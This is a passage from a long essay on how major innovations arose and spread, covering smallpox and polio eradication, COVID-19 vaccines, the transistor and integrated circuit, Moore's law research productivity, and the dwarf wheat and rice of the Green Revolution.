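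A simple calculation shows why so few vaccinations could be enough. Suppose each patient would infect R other people if nobody were immune. An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one person on average, so vaccinators must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the infections. For smallpox, R was around 5, which gives 80 per cent. A mass campaign has to immunise about that share of the whole population, because nobody knows where the next case will appear, whereas a team that has found the patients needs to protect that share of their contacts, who may number only a few hundred villagers. This works only if the team can find patients quickly. Smallpox patients were easy to find because they had an obvious rash, and they infected few people before it appeared.

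Eastern Nigeria was a favourable place to try containment because smallpox seems to have entered most of the region from the north and died out rather than circulating permanently. By June 1968, when Foege proposed putting containment first everywhere, the rest of western and central Africa had also received some 40 million vaccinations, so success there was not a test of containment alone.

Containment required far more workers in the Indian subcontinent. The review *Smallpox* describes teams that isolated each patient at home, supplied food, hired a 24-hour guard and vaccinated residents of villages up to 5 kilometres away. At one time, 150,000 field workers were searching from village to village. The programme also paid beggar families with smallpox small sums to stay in isolation.

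Henderson considers the heat-stable vaccine and the better technique even more critical than containment. The decline of smallpox in eastern and southern Africa supports this view, because it happened even where campaigns were poorly run, and only three countries still had the disease at the end of 1971. But Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan still had smallpox in 1973 despite years of mass vaccination, and it disappeared there only once large teams searched for cases and contained each outbreak. Eradication probably required both better vaccination and containment, though in different places.

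Money was also an obstacle. WHO's member states voted for eradication in 1959 but set aside no special funds, and until 1966 WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters working on it. The member states approved a dedicated budget of 2.4 million dollars a year by a very narrow margin. The whole programme cost about 300 million dollars between 1967 and 1979, according to Fenner and colleagues. By comparison, the United States, which no longer had smallpox, spent 150 million dollars in 1968 on protecting itself from the disease. The last natural outbreak occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Independent commissions then spent more than two years checking that no cases remained, and WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

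### Why polio has been harder

Smallpox had an unusual set of features that helped the eradication campaign. The virus infected only humans and had no long-term carriers, so it had no reservoir between outbreaks. Survivors were immune for life. People infected without symptoms did not pass it on, and the rash made other cases easy to recognise. The vaccine needed only one dose and no refrigeration in the field. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* adds that a successful vaccination left a visible reaction on the skin, so even untrained staff could check whether it had worked.

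Polio shares some of these features, including a virus that infects only humans. But the oral vaccine must be refrigerated until shortly before use and takes at least three doses. According to Fenner and colleagues, at most one infected person in 1,000 becomes paralysed, so the virus can spread over a large area before anyone notices. Foege's method of vaccinating around each case is much less effective when a thousand people may have been infected before the first case is detected. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also regain its strength and cause outbreaks in places where few children have been vaccinated.

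WHO's member states resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, and have since come close. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). Only Pakistan and Afghanistan still have endemic wild polio, and Herriman's *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (2026) puts their combined total for 2025 at 52.

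The number has since stopped falling. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026, double its total for 2025, and its health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan confirmed its 11th case of the year around 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Together the two countries have had at least 53 cases, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. If one in 1,000 infections causes paralysis, 53 cases would mean more than 50,000 infected people. Polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, but the two countries lack a way to reach every child several times.

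### The COVID-19 vaccine

Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of their vaccine. It uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. A person's cells use these instructions to make the spike protein from the virus's surface, and the immune system responds to it.

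The US regulator authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December 2020, which was 342 days after the genome appeared. The time divides up as follows:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| First doses made and checked | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | 18% |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial and authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 | 42% |

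Design thus took well under one per cent of the time, so instant design would have brought authorisation forward by two days at most. Phase 1 of the trials began with 45 healthy adults and tested whether the vaccine was safe and which doses produced antibodies. Phase 2 started on 29 May and tested safety and antibodies in a wider group of 600 people, including older adults. Phase 3 tested whether the vaccine prevented disease. Investigators gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some to fall ill. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had developed COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. The groups were almost equal in size, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 11/185 of the cases, or 94 per cent.

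The investigators had to wait for infections to occur, but the trial ended sooner because the American epidemic grew worse that autumn. The regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. The developers saved time elsewhere by overlapping the trial phases, and governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

Moderna settled on a design in two days, but the German company BioNTech took longer. BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer tested four candidates in people from April and chose one in July, largely because its side effects were milder. Part of their design work happened during the trials, since nobody could have predicted the side effects from the genetic sequence. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later.

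The design was also quick because other people had already solved its hardest problems:

- **Modified RNA.** The body treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection and attacks it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed in 2005 that replacing one of RNA's four building blocks with a slightly altered version prevents most of this reaction. In 2008 they found that cells also make more protein from the altered RNA.
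- **Lipid particles.** Bare RNA breaks down quickly and rarely gets into cells, so the vaccines enclose it in tiny particles of fat. Chemists had spent decades improving these particles, mostly for drugs that switch genes off. The first such drug won approval in 2018.
- **The stabilised spike.** The spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the later shape protect poorly. In 2017 researchers at the NIH and several universities published a way to lock the spike of a related virus, MERS, in its earlier shape by changing two of its building blocks. Moderna and the NIH made the same change in January 2020.

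None of the three was aimed at COVID-19, and each came from a different speciality. The vaccine took over 15 years, counting from Karikó and Weissman's paper. Researchers identified HIV in 1983 but, without similar earlier work to build on, found no effective vaccine in the next four decades.

Distribution was fast by historical standards but very uneven. A year after the first dose in Britain, about 56 per cent of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine also had to be stored at about −70 °C at first, which made it harder to deliver in the tropics than the freeze-dried smallpox vaccine of the 1960s.

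### Estimates of deaths averted

Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented between December 2020 and December 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. The difference was 14.4 million deaths using official COVID-19 deaths and 19.8 million using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. By the second estimate, vaccination prevented 63 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

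In the simulation without vaccines, people mix as much as they did in 2021. But governments had relaxed their restrictions partly because people were vaccinated, and with far more people dying they would probably have kept or tightened them. Some of the 19.8 million would then have survived without vaccines, but under longer lockdowns. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that vaccines averted far fewer deaths, about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, with a range from 1.4 to 4 million. They assumed lower death rates among infected people and weaker protection from the vaccine. The vaccines clearly saved millions of people, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

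The main estimate for older vaccines is by Shattock and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*. They modelled vaccines against 14 diseases from 1974, when WHO began its programme of routine childhood immunisation, and compared what happened with a scenario in which nobody received those vaccines. They estimate that vaccination prevented 154 million deaths over 50 years, 146 million of them among children under five, and that measles vaccine accounts for about 94 million of the total. They also attribute 40 per cent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality to vaccination. For many poor countries, they had to extrapolate to fill gaps in the data.

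Their total leaves out smallpox. An upper estimate for eradication is 60 to 80 million lives saved over the four decades after 1980, which assumes 1.5 to 2 million deaths a year, as in 1967. The global campaign saved fewer, because ordinary vaccination had already freed many countries of smallpox and would probably have freed more.

### McKeown's challenge

Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine at Birmingham, argued in the 1960s and 1970s that medicine had contributed little to the greatest fall in mortality in history. He gave most of the credit to better food and rising living standards. His argument was influential well beyond Britain. *The bio-psycho-social determinants of health* describes how McKeown and a 1974 Canadian government report persuaded a leading Canadian research programme to leave health care off its list of the main determinants of health.

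McKeown concluded by elimination that people had become more resistant to infectious diseases because they ate better. He compared causes of death in England and Wales in the years around 1850 with those in 1971 and found that infectious diseases accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in mortality, and airborne infections alone for about 40 per cent. Medicine came too late to explain most of this fall, because deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs had already dropped by more than four-fifths when the first effective drug, streptomycin, arrived in 1947. Cleaner water could explain the decline of cholera and typhoid but not of airborne diseases. McKeown also doubted that so many germs had become milder at once.

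McKeown had little direct evidence about food, which weakens this reasoning. The British historian Simon Szreter (1988) argued that McKeown had overlooked the work of local governments, which built sewers, inspected food and cleared overcrowded housing. Less crowding would also reduce airborne infections. Szreter pointed out that deaths from bronchitis rose for part of the time that tuberculosis was falling, so better nutrition had not protected people from airborne disease in general. Some of the change may even reflect changes in how doctors labelled deaths. *'A confession of ignorance'*, a study of Scottish death records, notes that most major theories of the mortality decline rely on counts of deaths by cause, so labelling errors affect rival theories as well as McKeown's.

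McKeown's comparison also starts too late to include the early gains from vaccination, which by 1850 had been reducing smallpox in England for half a century. Fenner and colleagues use earlier figures from France and Sweden, which both adopted the vaccine eagerly. In France, life expectancy for men rose from 23 years in 1795 to 38 in 1817–31, and in Sweden it rose from 35 in 1791–1815 to 40 in 1816–40. They attribute the increase primarily to vaccination. That is too confident, because 1795 was a year of war and severe food shortage in France, and Sweden's last war ended in 1814. The Swedish bishop Esaias Tegnér gave a more balanced explanation in 1833, when he attributed his country's growing population to "the peace, the vaccine and the potatoes" (quoted in Silfverdal, 2026, *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden*).

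Later researchers have tried to measure the effects of single causes. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) compared American cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, and concluded that clean water explained nearly half of the fall in urban mortality between 1900 and 1936. But Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) corrected errors in the data and found a much smaller effect. Filtration reduced infant deaths by around a tenth, but they found little sign that it lowered overall mortality. Neither result proves that nutrition was the main cause, and historians still disagree about how much it contributed.

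McKeown's thesis is compatible with Shattock and colleagues' estimate because the two concern different places and periods. In England, measles had become a rare cause of death well before the vaccine arrived in 1968. That year the disease killed roughly one in 5,000 reported patients. In western Africa in the same decade, it killed 4 to 5 per cent of those who caught it, and only malaria killed more children. The measles vaccine therefore came too late to explain much of England's decline in mortality, but in poorer countries it reached children whom better living standards had not yet protected.

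## The transistor

A transistor only lets a small electrical signal control a larger current, but people use it in hearing aids, missiles, washing machines and every modern computer, whereas a vaccine only protects people against one disease. Three physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the transistor in the 1940s, and they came upon the first working version while trying to fix a different design.

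### What a transistor does

An amplifier turns a weak signal into a stronger copy. Telephone companies needed amplifiers because a voice signal fades along a wire. *Shuttling between science and invention*, an essay by The Roots of Progress, describes how the vacuum tube made calls across the United States possible in the 1910s. In a vacuum tube, a hot filament gives off electrons, which cross empty space to a metal plate. A small voltage on a grid in between controls how many get through. Tubes were bulky, ran hot and burned out. One early computer used about 18,000 of them and filled a room. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, wanted a smaller, cooler substitute. It also hoped to replace the slow mechanical relays that connected calls in AT&T's exchanges.

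A transistor does the tube's job inside a solid crystal. The crystal is a semiconductor, such as germanium or silicon, which conducts electricity less well than a metal. Manufacturers change how it conducts by adding traces of other elements. An arsenic atom supplies one more electron than the crystal's bonds use, and these spare electrons carry current through n-type material. A boron atom supplies one too few, which leaves a gap, or "hole". Neighbouring electrons keep filling the gaps and leaving new ones, so the holes move through this p-type material as if they were positive charges. Current passes easily in only one direction where the two types meet.

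The junction transistor has a thin p-type layer, the base, between two n-type regions, the emitter and the collector. A small voltage on the base draws electrons into it from the emitter. Because the base is so thin, most of them reach the collector without recombining with a hole. If 99 out of every 100 get across, the base supplies one unit of current for every 99 that reach the collector, so a small change in the base current produces a change 99 times as large in the collector current. A stronger signal turns the transistor fully on or off, so it can also act as the kind of switch computers are built from.

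### The amplifier that failed

In *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, reconstructed the transistor's invention from laboratory records, letters and conversations with Bell Labs scientists. According to Nelson, the physicist William Shockley persuaded Bell Labs in 1945 to bring its solid-state researchers together in one group. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. The group included the theorist John Bardeen, the experimenter Walter Brattain, a physical chemist and an expert on circuits. Bell's metallurgists supplied the crystals.

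Many physicists already thought a semiconductor amplifier should be possible. Vacuum tubes passed current in only one direction, and adding a grid made them amplify. Semiconductors also passed current in one direction, so they ought to amplify too. But the active region of the crystal was far too thin to hold a grid.

Shockley proposed leaving the crystal alone and applying an electric field from outside. The field would change the number of electrons free to move, and so the current. He calculated that this "field-effect" device would amplify. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

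Bardeen suggested that the electrons were getting stuck at the surface of the crystal, in what he called surface states, where they could not carry current. Shockley and others had considered such states, but nobody had realised how much they mattered. Bardeen, Brattain and their colleagues began experiments to test the explanation and find a way around the problem. In December 1947, in one of these experiments, Bardeen and Brattain placed two metal contacts very close together on a piece of germanium. Connecting a battery to one contact increased the current through the other. The device was an amplifier, though it did not work on the principle they had been pursuing.

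The germanium was n-type, so electrons carried most of its current. The first contact was sending holes into it, and these travelled to the second. Physicists call the rarer carriers in a semiconductor "minority carriers". A theory published in 1931 implied that every semiconductor contained both electrons and holes, but researchers had concentrated almost entirely on the majority carriers. Once Shockley saw that minority carriers were important, he worked out the design of the junction transistor before anyone had built one. Bell announced the point-contact transistor in 1948 and a working junction transistor in 1951. The junction design was better in most ways and soon replaced the point-contact design.

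### Nelson on aiming research at a target

Nelson concludes that nobody could have planned this route. The group never chose the most promising amplifier from a list of possible ones, and the junction transistor could not have been on such a list before the surface experiments. The project's official purpose was to understand semiconductors, with devices as possible by-products. Nelson therefore advises companies that do basic research to choose projects by their scientific promise rather than by the value of one predicted invention. He would leave most of the choice to the scientists, who often have good hunches that they can't yet justify to a manager.

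Nelson thinks targets have some use. Shockley's wish for an amplifier drew the others towards the experiments that mattered. Nelson suspects that if someone with no interest in amplifiers had developed the same theory, it would have taken a while for anyone to see that it could lead to a device. Bell also steered its research through hiring. It employed no geneticists, for example. Other inventions, such as the jet engine and the automatic cotton picker, came from work aimed at one product from the start. Work on the transistor became like this once the device existed, and by 1950 more people at Bell were developing it than doing the research behind it.

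This is one case, and most of the evidence comes from the laboratory itself. Nelson admits that he found few specific examples of the informal cooperation he credits so heavily. Shockley's original target, the field-effect transistor, also turned out to be a good one. In 1959 Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng of Bell Labs made one work by growing a layer of oxide on silicon, which removed most of the surface states. Nearly all transistors in today's chips are of this type.

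The first design failed because physicists knew too little about surfaces. A program that could only vary the dimensions and voltages of Shockley's device would have kept failing, just as BASF's reactor tubes would have kept bursting if Bosch had blamed nitrogen and missed that hydrogen was attacking the steel. Bardeen had to ask a question about physics that was not part of the design problem.

Without Bell Labs, someone else would probably have invented the transistor soon afterward. Nelson thinks wartime and post-war research at Purdue University might have led to one. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently built a similar point-contact device in Paris in 1948.

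### Pure crystals, the planar process and the integrated circuit

The first transistors were hand-made and so erratic that, according to Nelson, slamming a door could change how they performed. Three later inventions made them reliable and cheap.

The first was zone refining. A junction transistor needs an extremely pure crystal, because stray atoms change its conductivity just as deliberate additions do. William Pfann, a Bell metallurgist, found a way to remove impurities from a bar of germanium. A heater moves slowly along the bar, melting a narrow band as it goes. Most impurities stay in the liquid more readily than they enter the solid, so the molten band carries them towards the far end. If an impurity is a tenth as concentrated in the newly frozen solid as in the liquid, the first germanium to freeze behind the heater contains a tenth of the original impurity, and later passes remove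 more. Pfann's method eventually left about one impurity atom in ten billion. Gordon Teal and John Little, also at Bell, had meanwhile learned to pull large single crystals from molten germanium.

Manufacturers then moved to silicon, which tolerates more heat and grows a stable layer of oxide. In 1955, after a furnace accident, Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick of Bell Labs discovered that this oxide keeps added elements out of the silicon beneath it. Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor used the discovery in his planar process of 1959. Workers grew oxide on a flat slice of silicon, used a photographic pattern to etch windows in the oxide, and let the added element diffuse through them. They repeated this for each region of the transistor. Hoerni left the oxide in place afterwards to protect the junctions from dirt and moisture. A factory could now make hundreds of nearly identical transistors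 on one slice.

Workers still had to cut the transistors apart and wire them into circuits. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made several components in a single piece of germanium, but he joined them by hand with fine wires. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild proposed laying metal lines over Hoerni's oxide, so that the same photographic process could make both the components and the connections. With this integrated circuit, nobody had to solder another wire to add a component. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and the largest chips now have more than 100 billion.

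Before integrated circuits were common, the transistor was useful but faced strong competition from the vacuum tube. Nelson reports that American sales of tubes were still roughly double those of transistors when he wrote, more than a decade after Bell announced the transistor. Tubes had improved too, partly because of the competition, and were still cheaper where size and power consumption mattered little.

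### Licences and the antitrust decree

Bell shared the transistor unusually freely. The US government had sued in January 1949 to break up AT&T's monopoly in telephone equipment, and Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for licences. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes a nine-day course that Bell held for its competitors in April 1952. More than 100 people from 40 companies attended, and the course included a visit to a transistor factory. Thirty companies then took a licence for 25,000 dollars, which counted towards later royalties.

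People also spread the knowledge when they changed jobs. Teal took his experience with crystals to Texas Instruments. Shockley left to start his own company in California, and eight of his employees, including Hoerni and Noyce, soon quit to found Fairchild.

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a decree that left AT&T intact but barred it from business outside telecommunications. Bell also had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. There were 7,820 of them, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force.

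Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with others that had the same publication year, technical class and number of earlier citations. Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent over the first five years relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent among large, older companies. Citations did not increase in telephone equipment, where competitors could now use Bell's patents but still could not sell to AT&T's operating companies, which bought from AT&T's own factories. The published version of 2020 also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

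Citations to the transistor patents followed a different pattern. They rose by about 52 per cent starting in 1953, just after Bell began offering standard licences, but did not rise much further in 1956, when the licences became free. Clear terms and good teaching therefore seem to have mattered more than removing the fee. The size of the effect is uncertain because, as Watzinger and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to find ordinary patents comparable to those on the transistor.

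### General-purpose technologies

Nelson noticed that the transistor had its greatest effect in products that would have been uneconomic with tubes, such as compact computers. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995) developed a theory of such general-purpose technologies, with semiconductors as a leading example. These technologies are widely used, have room for improvement, and have what they call innovational complementarities, meaning that improving the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. The technology may do very little by itself, so a hearing aid maker that buys better chips every year still needs expertise in hearing.

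A simplified example shows how these complementarities work. Let z be the quality of chips and T the amount of research a user industry does. Suppose the industry gains zT from its research, which costs T²/2. Its profit, zT − T²/2, reaches its maximum of z²/2 when T equals z. If chips become twice as good, the industry does twice as much research and its profit quadruples.

Chip makers collect only part of the profit from better chips, so they invest less in improving them than would be best for the economy as a whole. User industries also invest too little, because they ignore how their purchases help pay for better chips that other industries will use. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both sides will tend to innovate too little and too late, and that a large, predictable buyer can help. For integrated circuits, that buyer was the US government, which bought nearly all the early output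 for missiles and spacecraft.

Other economists have since applied the term to lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) worry that history may be too short for so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some of these technologies are parts of larger ones.

The same problem arises in electronics, where the general-purpose technology could be the transistor, the integrated circuit or the computer. The choice affects the argument for narrow AI. The claim that transformative technologies each do one thing is true of a single transistor, which only controls a current, but not of a computer, which can carry out any procedure that somebody can write as a program, given enough time and memory. Much of the transistor's effect on the world comes through computers.

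### Electric motors and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour of work grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Paul David (1990), an economic historian at Stanford, answered Solow with the history of electric power. Pethokoukis (2023) gives David's main figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1900, about two decades after Thomas Edison's first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until around the 1920s.

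David attributed much of the delay to existing factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove its machines through overhead shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with electric motors, or used one motor for each group of machines, but kept the shafts, so the savings were modest. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which allowed a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. A fault or alteration in one department no longer stopped the whole factory. But it was unprofitable to tear down a factory that still worked, and architects and engineers needed time to learn how to design the new kind.

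The gains were large when they came. David and Wright calculate that American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital it used for about three decades, then by over 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent in the same decade.

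David and Wright credit a combination of electricity, changes in the labour market and high investment. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better, and high investment in the 1920s gave them new factories in which to do it.

David's comparison looked prescient when American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers and networks. But the faster growth lasted only about ten years. Slow adoption is also a better explanation for why a new technology's gains are missing from the statistics than for the fall in growth, which began in the 1970s, before most offices had computers.

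### How much research Moore's law required

In 1965 Gordon Moore, one of Fairchild's founders, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. He later changed this to every two years, and chip makers kept roughly to that pace for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

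They define research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling every two years means continuous growth of about 35 per cent a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2), and they treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To estimate the number of researchers, they divide the total research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, not a head count. That number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

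The factor depends on whose spending counts. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues also weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, which reduces the factor to 8. Counting only Intel's spending raises it to 347, but that figure mostly reflects the growth of one start-up, which did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Missing data from early companies would exaggerate the decline, so Bloom and colleagues try to avoid this by including companies that have since disappeared.

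Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, objects to measuring progress by percentage growth. It points out that a doubling today adds vastly more transistors than a doubling in the 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. The number of transistors on a chip doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, which multiplied it by about 3 million. Research effort grew 18-fold, so each researcher was adding some 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip by the end of the period. Whether ideas have become harder to find depends on whether one idea means a doubling or a fixed number of added transistors. But the 18-fold increase in effort is real on either view, and growth models built on diminishing research returns use percentage growth because living standards are usually measured that way.

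Transistor counts are also an incomplete measure of progress. Chip makers have put more effort into reducing chips' energy use, which adds to research spending without necessarily increasing the number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues mention this shift but consider their result sound for the historical period.

They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine, and according to Nintil, a blog on science and economics, a follow-up study found it outside the United States. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues challenged the wider conclusion. Using 45 years of data on American companies, they found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and company growth had stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting had declined. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, since a trivial patent counts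 as much as Shockley's unless the researcher corrects for quality. Still, these data suggest that a shortage of ideas does not fully explain slower growth.

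## The Green Revolution

A better wheat variety mainly yields more grain, unlike a better chip, which improves products in many industries. In the 1960s farmers in Asia and Latin America began to plant short varieties of wheat and rice that could use far more fertiliser than the tall ones they replaced. Harvests rose so fast that William Gaud, the head of the American aid agency, called the change a "green revolution", in contrast to the Soviets' red one. Norman Borlaug, the American plant scientist who bred the wheat, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. Admirers still credit him with saving a billion lives, though one critic puts the number at zero.

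### Why heavily fertilised wheat fell over

Nitrogen makes wheat grow more grain but also longer stalks. Many traditional varieties stood more than 150 centimetres tall, and when farmers fertilised them heavily, wind and rain knocked the top-heavy plants flat. Farmers call this lodging, and it can ruin much of a crop. Borlaug (1968), in *Wheat Breeding and its Impact on World Food Supply*, reports that Mexican farmers never harvested more than 4.5 tons per hectare from the best tall varieties, because the plants lodged at 80 kilograms or more of nitrogen per hectare.

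The remedy was a shorter plant. In 1935, a Japanese experiment station had released Norin 10, a very short wheat bred from a native dwarf and two American varieties. It carries two genes that make it respond less to gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems, so it grows only 60 to 110 centimetres tall. Its leaves capture about as much energy as a tall plant's, but less goes into the stalk and more into the grain. The short, stiff stalk can also carry a heavier head without falling over. Borlaug (1970) reported in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, that each kilogram of nitrogen added 10 kilograms of grain to the old tall wheat and 20 to 25 kilograms or more to the new varieties.

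### Borlaug's breeding in Mexico

In 1943 the Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation began a joint programme to raise food production. Mexico was importing more than half its wheat, and its farmers averaged 750 kilograms per hectare. In the northern state of Sonora, a fungus called stem rust had devastated the crop three years running. Borlaug joined the programme in 1944.

To breed a new variety, Borlaug crossed two existing ones, planted the seeds, kept the best plants and repeated the selection until the offspring were uniform. This takes several generations, and while most breeders grew one a year, Borlaug grew two. He sowed the first in autumn in Sonora, close to sea level, then took the seed south to Toluca, about 2,600 metres up in the central highlands, and sowed the second in May. This halved the time needed to breed a variety, to about three and a half years at most.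 His superior, George Harrar, wanted to concentrate the research in the highlands, where rust and poor soil were the main problems, and AgBioWorld recounts that the disagreement nearly led Borlaug to resign.

Growing wheat at both sites also selected for insensitivity to day length, a trait Borlaug had not identified in advance. Many wheats rely on day length to time their flowering, which limits them to a narrow range of latitudes. Sonora and Toluca are ten degrees of latitude apart, and the days grew shorter after sowing in Sonora but longer after sowing in Toluca. Plants that depended on day length did badly at one site or the other, so Borlaug's team discarded them. He had wanted varieties that would grow all over Mexico so that the country would need to multiply seed of only a few. The surviving varieties also grew well in many other countries, and he thought it would have been impossible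 to transfer them to India and Pakistan without this adaptability.

Borlaug's team recognised by 1948 that lodging was limiting yields, but a search of the US government's world wheat collection found no usable short plant. In 1953 Orville Vogel, a breeder in Washington State who had crossed Norin 10 with American wheats, sent the team a few seeds. Rust killed the plants in 1954 before they produced viable seed. The next year's crosses worked, though many offspring had sterile pollen, shrivelled grain or poor resistance to rust, and correcting these faults took several more years. The first dwarf varieties reached Mexican farmers in 1961, with a potential yield of 9 tons per hectare. The Norin 10 crosses had also brought in genes for more stalks per plant and more grains per head.

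Much of this work, like BASF's catalyst trials, was a search for a known target. The team knew it needed a short, rust-resistant plant and had a routine for making and testing candidates. But searching for shorter straw alone would not have produced a wheat suited to India, because that also required the two-site scheme, which Borlaug had adopted for other reasons.

Dwarf wheat was also only part of Mexico's success. Fertiliser, rust resistance and better farming methods had already raised the national average yield from 750 kilograms per hectare in 1945 to 1,700 in 1961. The average then reached 2,790 in 1967 as the dwarf varieties spread. In Borlaug's field experiments on some of the poorest soil in central Mexico, the best available tall variety yielded as little as 180 kilograms per hectare without fertiliser and 4,200 with the best fertiliser treatment. He estimated that a dwarf variety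 would have yielded 6,500 or more with the same treatment. Fertiliser therefore accounted for most of the increase there, but by his estimate a dwarf variety could raise the fertilised yield by more than half.

### IR8 rice

Traditional tropical rice lodged for the same reason as wheat. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations and the Philippine government created the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) at Los Baños in the Philippines. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that IRRI averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, while India's national rice programme made no more than a few dozen. In 1962 IRRI's breeders crossed Peta, a tall, vigorous rice from Indonesia, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short one from Taiwan. A single gene from the Taiwanese parent shortened the stem. IRRI released the best of the offspring as IR8 in 1966.

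IR8 raised harvests quickly in the Philippines and in West Pakistan, where farmers had irrigation. It did less well in the monsoon climate of eastern India and East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and many people disliked its chalky grain. Breeders dealt with these faults in later varieties.

Unlike Bell Labs, the public institutes charged no licence fee. Farmers could also save part of one harvest to sow the next, so many of the new varieties spread through sales and gifts between neighbours.

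### Seed, water and prices in India

India began testing the Mexican dwarf wheats in 1963. It imported 250 tons of seed in 1965 for trials on farms and 18,000 tons in 1966. Breeders normally multiply a new variety from a small stock over several seasons, and Borlaug estimated that buying seed in bulk saved India and Pakistan three to five years. By the 1969–70 season, Mexican varieties and their descendants covered 35 per cent of India's 14 million hectares of wheat. The national wheat harvest rose from 12.3 million tons in 1965, then a record, to 20 million in 1970.

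The seed needed several complementary inputs to produce these harvests:

- **Fertiliser.** Borlaug called it "the fuel that has powered its forward thrust". Indian farmers used 538,000 tons of nitrogen in 1964–65, only a few kilograms per hectare of crops, and 1.2 million tons five years later.
- **Water.** Dwarf wheat did best under irrigation. Farmers sank private tube wells, which are narrow drilled wells with a pump, and by 1969 India had almost a quarter of a million of them. The government helped with loans, subsidies and rural electricity to run the pumps.
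- **Prices and credit.** The government paid more for wheat, which made it worthwhile to spend money on growing it, and farmers could borrow to buy seed and fertiliser.
- **Local research.** Borlaug judged that about three-quarters of the Mexican advice on how to grow the wheat applied directly in India and Pakistan. Scientists there worked out the rest while the imported seed was being multiplied. Indian breeders also selected new varieties from Mexican material, some of which soon did better than the originals.

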